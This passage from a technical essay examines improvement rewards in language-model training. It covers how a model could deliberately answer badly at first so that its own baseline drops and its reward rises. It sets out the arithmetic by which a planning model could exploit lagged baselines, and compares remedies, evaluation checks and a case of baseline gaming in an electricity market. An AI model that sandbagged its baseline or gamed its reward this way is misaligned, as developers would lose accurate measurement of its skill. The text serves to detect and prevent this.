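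The model would also need a reason to increase the reward. Kimi's instructions gave it one, and the model that Qi and colleagues trained acquired one by cheating on other tasks. An improvement reward might also create such a reason by reinforcing bad first answers that began by chance, but it could equally produce a habit of answering badly at first without any plan to increase the reward.

If a reasoning model started to fail on purpose, training could spread the behaviour much faster than it spreads accidental failures. Suppose the update compares eight samples per question and credits the first answers with the gap. If only 1 per cent of samples contain a useful failure, about 8 per cent of questions will have at least one for the update to reinforce. At Kimi's original rate of 43 per cent, about 99 per cent of questions would have one.

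The chart-drawing model rarely produced small, repairable flaws by chance, but a model that can choose how badly to answer could produce them on purpose, for instance by leaving a single fault in its first program. Rewarding the first attempt directly would then do less to protect the quality of that attempt.

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a reasoning model, rewarding one for improvement and the other only for correct answers. They would then test both without help, sometimes adding a truthful statement that a low score would raise a later reward. If only the copy trained on improvement scored lower, and only when it saw the statement, it would have learned from that training to respond to the incentive. If it scored lower with or without the statement, the cause could be a learned habit or damage to the shared weights.

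## Frozen, lagged and external baselines compared

The most direct way to protect against a falling baseline is to measure it on something other than the model in training. A designer can use a fixed earlier copy of the model (a frozen baseline), a slowly updated average of its past weights (a lagged baseline), or a different model or fixed standard (an external baseline).

Suppose a model scores 0.80 with help throughout training, while its unassisted score drops from 0.60 to 0.40 and stays there. The measured gain then depends on the baseline:

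| Baseline | Before the drop | Just after | 693 updates later | Long after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Frozen at the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lagged, decay 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| External, fixed at 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a frozen or external baseline, a drop in the model's own baseline performance doesn't increase its reward. The drop also doesn't show up in the measured gain, so developers have to look for it separately.

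### A frozen baseline leaves an ordinary reward

Let A be the assisted score and c(x) the frozen copy's score on question x. The copy's weights never change, so c(x) doesn't depend on the trained weights θ:

∇E[A − c(x)] = ∇E[A] − ∇E[c(x)] = ∇E[A]

The gradient is the same as if the reward were A alone. Under GRPO, the two gradients match exactly in every update because c(x) cancels within each group, just as RLP's baseline does.

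Freezing therefore removes the incentive to lower the baseline by turning the improvement reward into an ordinary reward for good assisted answers. It also brings back the weakness that subtracting the baseline was meant to fix. Suppose the frozen copy can answer a question alone, and the current model answers it correctly eight times, four of them after a pointless tool call. All eight samples earn 0, whereas an ordinary reward would give each of them 1. Under both rewards the samples score equally, so the update doesn't discourage the pointless calls. A designer who wants to discourage them could subtract a small amount from the reward for each call.

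With a frozen baseline, the measured gain also stops reflecting how much the tool helps. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the tool's contribution to Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 8.2 points to 4.9 when measured against the current model. Measured against a copy frozen at the start, it would have risen to 21.2 points, mostly because the model had become better at answering without the tool.

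### When a frozen baseline still matters

The equivalence holds only for plain subtraction. Suppose the designer replaces negative differences with zero and the frozen score is 0.6. A policy that always scores 0.6 gets zero reward. A policy that scores 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half has a lower average score, 0.5, but its average reward is 0.1. The clipped reward favours the worse policy because every score below 0.6 gets zero reward, however low it is.

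Using a ratio as the reward concentrates training on questions the frozen copy did badly on. If the reward is the assisted score A divided by the frozen copy's score c(x), an extra 0.1 of assisted score adds 1 to the reward where the copy scored 0.1, but only 0.2 where it scored 0.5. Standard GRPO mostly undoes this weighting, because dividing by the spread of a group's rewards removes any factor that the whole group shares.

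A model that chooses its own tasks can also choose its baseline. Suppose it now scores 0.70 on one kind of problem where the frozen copy scored 0.20, and 0.95 on another where the copy scored 0.90. The gains are 0.50 and 0.05, so training steers the model toward the first kind. The designer may want this, but the copy may have scored badly for a trivial reason, such as an unfamiliar answer format. Training would then steer the model toward problems where its higher score doesn't reflect real improvement.

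Choosing the checkpoint with the largest gain is safe within a single run, because every checkpoint has the same frozen baseline and the largest gain therefore belongs to the checkpoint with the best assisted score. Using gains to compare runs from different starting models is less safe. A run that goes from 0.40 alone to 0.70 with help gains 0.30, so it ranks above a run that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 and gains 0.20, even though its assisted score is lower.

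### Lowering the baseline before it freezes

A frozen baseline preserves any distortion present when it was frozen. The small code-writing model from Cho and colleagues lost most of its first-attempt accuracy during preparatory fine-tuning, though nobody had tried to lower it, and regained it during reinforcement learning. The model's gain would be 36 points measured against a baseline frozen after the fine-tuning, but about 1 point against one frozen before it.

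Distorting a baseline has also made money in electricity markets. In 2007 ISO New England, which operates the region's power grid, ran a programme that paid large customers for using less grid power than they normally did. It set each customer's baseline from average use on the first five business days after approval, then paid for the difference between the baseline and metered use. A customer with a baseline of 19 megawatts (MW) that drew 16 MW was paid for saving 3 MW. Here a higher baseline meant a larger payment, so customers had an incentive to use extra power while the operator was measuring their baseline.

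Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, ran a generator that supplied part of its power. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records what the company admitted. On each of the five days when its baseline was measured, Lincoln turned the generator down by 3 MW shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m. and back up just after it ended at 6 p.m. The replacement power cost about $10,000. The first day of participation brought in $5,015, of which Lincoln kept about 85 per cent, so three such days would have covered the cost. By February 2008 Lincoln had received $379,016.

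FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) explains that ISO New England designed this baseline to update daily, as a weighted average of the old baseline and the new day's use. But it left out every day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to save power, presumably so that real savings wouldn't lower the baseline. A customer could therefore hold the baseline still by making an acceptable offer every day. Lincoln offered at the minimum price on almost every working day, and ISO New England nearly always accepted. The baseline changed only nine times, falling from 19.39 to 17.73 MW. If ordinary use stayed near 16 MW, those nine changes removed about half of the excess above it.

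Rumford Paper, another Maine mill, followed a similar but larger plan proposed by an energy consultant. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford expected to spend an extra $120,000 on power during the baseline period and to recover it within a week. The company received $2,836,419, but admitted that it went back to running the mill and generator as it had before the baseline period and never cut its consumption in response to an accepted offer.

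In their settlements, both companies admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. FERC had found that Lincoln committed fraud. Lincoln had denied misleading anyone on purpose, and it settled while in bankruptcy, before a court had ruled on the finding. According to the journalist Tux Turkel, the consultant in the Rumford case maintained that it had broken no rules and that the programme turned out to have a design flaw.

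The managers of these mills knew the payment rules, so the cases can't show that a language model would behave the same way. But they do show how freezing a baseline can make distortion more profitable. Five days of buying extra power brought the mills more than six months of payments, whereas a baseline that kept updating would have forced them to keep buying it or lose the false savings. For a model, the corresponding precaution is to measure the baseline before any training that mentions or rewards a gap, and to compare several earlier checkpoints in case one is unusually weak.

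### How long a lagged baseline takes to follow

With a decay of 0.999, each update moves the baseline copy one thousandth of the way toward the current weights. If the current weights change once and then stay put, the old weights' share of the copy after n updates is 0.999ⁿ. It reaches one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693

If skill changes in proportion to the weights, a lasting drop in unassisted skill lowers the baseline by half of that drop after about 693 updates, and by 90 per cent of it after about 2,300. These figures are rough because real networks aren't linear, and a blend of two sets of weights can perform better or worse than either.

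Within a single update, a lagged baseline is as fixed as a frozen one, so subtracting it from the reward doesn't change the average gradient. Trial-and-error learning can't exploit the delay either, because it makes an output more likely based on the reward that output earned, and the extra reward from a lower baseline arrives hundreds of updates later, for other outputs. RLP can't test this protection because its averaged copy of the model drops out of the update.

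A selection process outside the update could exploit the delay if it ran at long enough intervals. In the opening example, the drop of 0.20 adds 0.02 to the measured gain after 100 updates but 0.13 after 1,000. Population-based training that copied the learners with the largest gains would therefore favour low baselines more strongly if it compared learners less often.

A model that planned across updates could also exploit the lagged baseline, but it would lose some reward at first. Suppose that lowering its unassisted skill by 0.20 also lowers its assisted score by 0.05. Its reward would be below the old level for about the first 290 updates, and it would not make up the loss until about update 600. It would also have to make the change last in its weights, which it doesn't control directly. The cheating model that Qi and colleagues trained showed no sign of pursuing reward beyond the current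 episode.

Freezing or lagging the baseline doesn't help if the starting model already recognises baseline tests and fails them on purpose, because a copy of that model will probably do the same from the first update.

As with RLP, the lag also inflates the measured gain of a model that is improving in general. In a long training run, the averaged weights trail the current ones by about 1,000 updates. If unassisted accuracy rises steadily by one point every 100 updates, the lag adds about 10 points to the measured gain.

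### What freezing costs in self-distillation

No published experiment compares current, frozen and lagged baselines for the same improvement reward. The closest evidence comes from self-distillation, in which one network is both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution, and training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's. Because the teacher is a training target, a bad one moves the student in the wrong direction, whereas errors in a baseline often cancel out. These studies therefore show how quickly a copy becomes stale or unstable, but not whether a model would lower its baseline.

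In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) compared four teachers while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition programming. The figures are percentage accuracies over the first 90 steps, from three runs per teacher.

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 36.1 | 29.8 |
| Frozen starting weights | 48.8 | 44.4 |
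| Running average of the weights | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Trust region | 50.6 | 45.6 |

The trust-region teacher blends the predictions of the starting and current networks so that the target can't move far. Training with the current weights as teacher eventually broke down. Freezing the teacher's weights prevented this, and scores were at most 1.8 points below the best alternative.

The two best teachers were fairly close to frozen. The trust-region blend gave the starting network a weight of 99 per cent. The running average used a decay of 0.99, so if it updated once per step, the starting weights still made up about 40 per cent of it after 90 steps. Freezing the teacher could well be a greater disadvantage over a much longer run.

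Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, argue that sharing weights between teacher and student forces a choice between a stable target and a teacher that can improve. A frozen teacher keeps the target stable, but the student has less and less to learn from it and can't get past what the starting model knew. A teacher that uses the current weights can keep improving, but each update to the student also changes the teacher, and nothing guarantees that the change is for the better. Refreshing the teacher at intervals keeps the target stable between refreshes, but the longer the interval, the more outdated the target becomes. Their own method refreshes the teacher every 10 steps.

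The ceiling seems less strict in practice than in their proof. Hübotter and colleagues found that the teacher solved at most 42.5 per cent of the problems in their tests of different kinds of feedback before training. A student trained with a frozen teacher reached 48.8 per cent. One likely reason is that only the teacher's weights were frozen, and its prompts could still include correct solutions that the improving student had just found.

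Drift matters less for a baseline that is only subtracted. An unstable copy would make the measured gain hard to interpret, but it wouldn't pull the model toward bad answers. Where the baseline affects the update, as with clipping, these results suggest that a frozen copy is good enough for a short run but should be refreshed occasionally during a long one. Each refresh lowers the baseline if the model's unassisted skill has dropped since the last one, so developers should check for a drop first.

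### An external bar at the wrong height

An external baseline doesn't change when the trained model drifts, so the model can't lower it by giving worse unassisted answers. If the reward simply subtracts the baseline, the baseline cancels out, just as a frozen one does. Its height matters when the reward has a threshold. For example, the image model's improvement reward protected first answers only up to the outside model's level.

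Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teach-to-Reason*, show the effect of a baseline that is too hard to beat. They trained 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models to answer questions about chest X-rays. Part of the training signal was how often a judge model preferred the trained model's reasoning to that of a separate teacher, which could also see the correct answer and the radiology report. They made three successively stronger versions of the teacher and trained against each one separately, keeping it fixed throughout.

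| Reference during training | Average accuracy on six test sets |
|---|---|
| No reference, right answers only | 25.8% |
| Original teacher | 33.2% |
| Teacher after one round of training | 33.7% |
| After two rounds | 27.1% |
| After three rounds | 27.1% |
| Teacher strengthened in stages | 37.9% |

The model's win rate against the two strongest teachers stayed near zero, so the comparison barely distinguished better reasoning from worse. Its win rate against the original teacher rose and then levelled off, and fewer and fewer groups of samples gave the model anything to learn from. Raising the baseline in stages worked best.

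The staged teacher's advantage was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 39.9 per cent with it and 37.2 per cent with the fixed original teacher. The same model had scored 42.5 per cent one stage earlier, so a harder baseline isn't always better. Han and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, and their reward is a win rate instead of a difference in scores. The results still suggest that an external baseline needs adjusting as the model improves. If the adjustment depends on the trained model's own scores, the model could again keep the baseline low by doing badly.

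### Separate weights

A designer can also have one network produce the unassisted answers and train another to provide the help. Training the helper then can't damage the unassisted skill, either through the credit the helper receives or through shared weights. The search agents with a fixed answer model work this way. The arrangement needs a second model, and it measures how much the helper helps that model, which may differ from how much it would help others.

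Using a separate baseline network also gives up the benefits of sharing weights. The models that Ma and colleagues trained with a tool also became much better at working without the tool, whereas a separate, untrained baseline network would have learned nothing. If the designer also trains the separate network on correct answers, it becomes an external baseline that rises over time.

### Rewarding the unassisted answer directly

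With the weights from the earlier formula, w on the unassisted score q₁ and a on the improvement to the assisted score q₂, the reward is

w·q₁ + a·(q₂ − q₁) = (w − a)·q₁ + a·q₂

As before, w must exceed a for the direct reward to outweigh the gap. With w = 1 and a = 0.5, for example, the reward is the average of the two scores. Making the improvement reward safe this way again turns it into an ordinary reward, this time for two answers instead of one.

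Unlike a frozen baseline, the direct reward trains the model to keep its unassisted skill, provided that the update includes the unassisted answers. This counters both drift and the incentive to answer badly. It also removes the motive for deliberate failure in a model that aims for a high total reward, because failing the baseline loses more reward than it gains. Giving each turn its own credit removes only the incentive that acts through the update, and a penalty on drift limits good changes to the first answer as well as bad ones.

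The formula doesn't cover bonuses of a fixed size, since a model can earn the whole bonus from a tiny flaw in its first answer. The direct reward can also leave too little room for improvement, as it did for the chart-drawing model, which almost stopped revising. If the baseline comes from a separate run, generating and training on those extra answers also takes more compute.

### Judges outside the training loop

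A developer can leave the reward unchanged and use a separate evaluation to decide whether to keep the trained model. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robots and self-driving software that improve in rounds. In each round, a judge scores the model's behaviour, training reinforces the behaviour that scored well, and the same judge then usually decides whether the new version is better. The study added a second judge whose test conditions stayed hidden from the training process.

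A false gain can arise in two ways. First, the judge can make errors on the cases it evaluates. In one round of a robot task, a judge meant to recognise success accepted 65 of 196 failures. Second, a gain can be real but fail to carry over to new conditions. Some driving models improved on the scenes used inside the loop but got worse in a city they hadn't seen. Even a judge with no errors on the familiar scenes would have kept 8 of 15 such models. This second problem also applies to improvement rewards, because a model can keep its unassisted skill on the training questions and lose it elsewhere.

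The hidden judge runs the old and new versions on the same conditions and compares their scores, adding conditions until the result is clear or the budget runs out. It accepts the new version only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above zero, and goes back to the old version if the result is still undecided. At the confidence level Huang and colleagues chose, each decision has at most a 5 per cent chance of keeping a version that isn't better, assuming nobody fitted the new version to the test. On driving models whose real change they knew, the test accepted 11 of the 12 that had improved and none of the 59 that had got worse.

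In a driving system that could genuinely improve, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the hidden judge and to 0.649 with the system's own judge. The hidden judge's benefit was less clear in the robot tasks. In repeat tests, success rates rose by 18 percentage points with the hidden judge and 21 with the ordinary one. On new starting positions, they rose by 6 points with the hidden judge and 2 with the ordinary one.

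For an improvement reward, the hidden test should include unassisted questions. A developer could go back to the previous version whenever unassisted accuracy had fallen by more than a set margin, even if the measured gain had grown. This also protects against choosing checkpoints by their gain. The main drawback is the need for fresh test questions, because questions reused to decide many rounds gradually become part of the training.

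A judge used to correct rewards has to act before the group's average is computed. In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how one false reward affects a group. Suppose seven of eight samples earn 0 and the eighth earns a high reward it doesn't deserve. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If a judge discounts the eighth sample only after this step, the other seven still have their −0.38. A deliberately bad first answer could hurt the honest samples in its group in the same way. Tian and colleagues therefore reduce a doubtful sample's weight before computing the average.

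They also used a third judge only for evaluation. In medical reasoning, the score it gave rose from 0.271 to 0.317 with their method, and the training score exceeded it by 0.232, down from 0.294. They could not have detected the remaining gap without a judge that was kept out of training.

A more cautious approach screens each piece of experience before the model learns from it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), a simple agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using its current estimate of long-term reward, held fixed for the comparison, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

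In four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this largely kept agents from exploiting faulty rewards, and they did about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, accepting an experience can't make the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε. But the estimate has to start from data free of the exploit, because an agent whose early experience included it might accept it, much as a frozen baseline preserves a bad starting score. Training two copies of a large language model for each check would also take a great deal of compute.

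### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | Reward for a lower baseline, with plain subtraction | No longer measures the help; preserves a bad start; unassisted skill can still drift | The gradient calculation; Hübotter and colleagues on the cost of freezing |
| Lagged baseline | Learning by trial and error to lower the baseline | Slow selection can exploit it; counts general progress as help | The lag calculation; no direct experiment |
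| External baseline | Changes in the model moving the bar | A bar that is too high, too low or stale | Han and colleagues; the image model |
| Separate weights | Damage to unassisted skill from training the helper | A second model; no shared learning | Search agents with a fixed answer model |
| Direct reward for unassisted answers | All three ways of lowering the baseline, if w exceeds a | Extra training samples; possibly less revision | The chart-drawing model |
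| Judge outside the loop | Keeping a version that only looks better in training | Fresh tests for every decision | Huang and colleagues |

The direct reward applies to the widest range of cases, and it works well with an outside judge. A frozen baseline requires the fewest resources for developers who only want to report progress against a fixed starting point.

### A check for any run

Whatever the reward, developers can measure whether unassisted performance has fallen. They should plot it for checkpoints throughout the run, because a single early test can miss a later fall. The image model's first answers, for example, got better before they collapsed.

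They should then measure it again with independent prompts, meaning new conversations that don't mention a tool, a second attempt or a score, and that use wording that didn't appear in training. Even before training, describing a tool that Qwen3-VL couldn't use lowered its accuracy by 13 points. The starting model needs to answer the same questions with the same prompts and the same limit on answer length, because a model allowed longer answers can reason within them.

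Here is an imaginary run, tested on 1,000 questions that weren't used in training.

| | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With help | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| Unassisted, training prompt | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Unassisted, independent prompt | 62% | 63% | +1 |
| Gain over training prompt | 20 | 39 | +19 |
| Gain over independent prompt | 18 | 21 | +3 |

The training reward almost doubles, rising by 19 points, but 15 of those points come from worse unassisted answers and only 4 from better assisted ones. The reward therefore overstates how much more valuable the help has become.

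The developers can check whether the fall is due to chance by comparing the two models question by question. Suppose the trained model fails 210 questions that the starting model got right, and gets right 60 that the starting model failed. The net loss is 150 questions, or 15 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On the independent prompt, suppose the trained model lost 70 questions and gained 80. The standard error is then about 1.2 points, so the 1-point rise could easily be noise.

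In this example, the model can still answer alone and does so when nothing suggests that help will follow. Its score falls only with the training prompt, which points to a learned habit or deliberate failure. If the independent score had also dropped, say to 47 per cent, the most likely explanation would be real damage to unassisted skill, although a model that fails every test it recognises would produce the same numbers.

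A control run that differs only in rewarding correct assisted answers instead of improvement can then show whether the improvement reward caused the fall in unassisted accuracy. If the control's unassisted accuracy with the training prompt stays near 60 per cent, the improvement reward is probably the cause. If it also drops to about 45 per cent, training on assisted answers is the more likely cause, and changing the baseline won't fix it.
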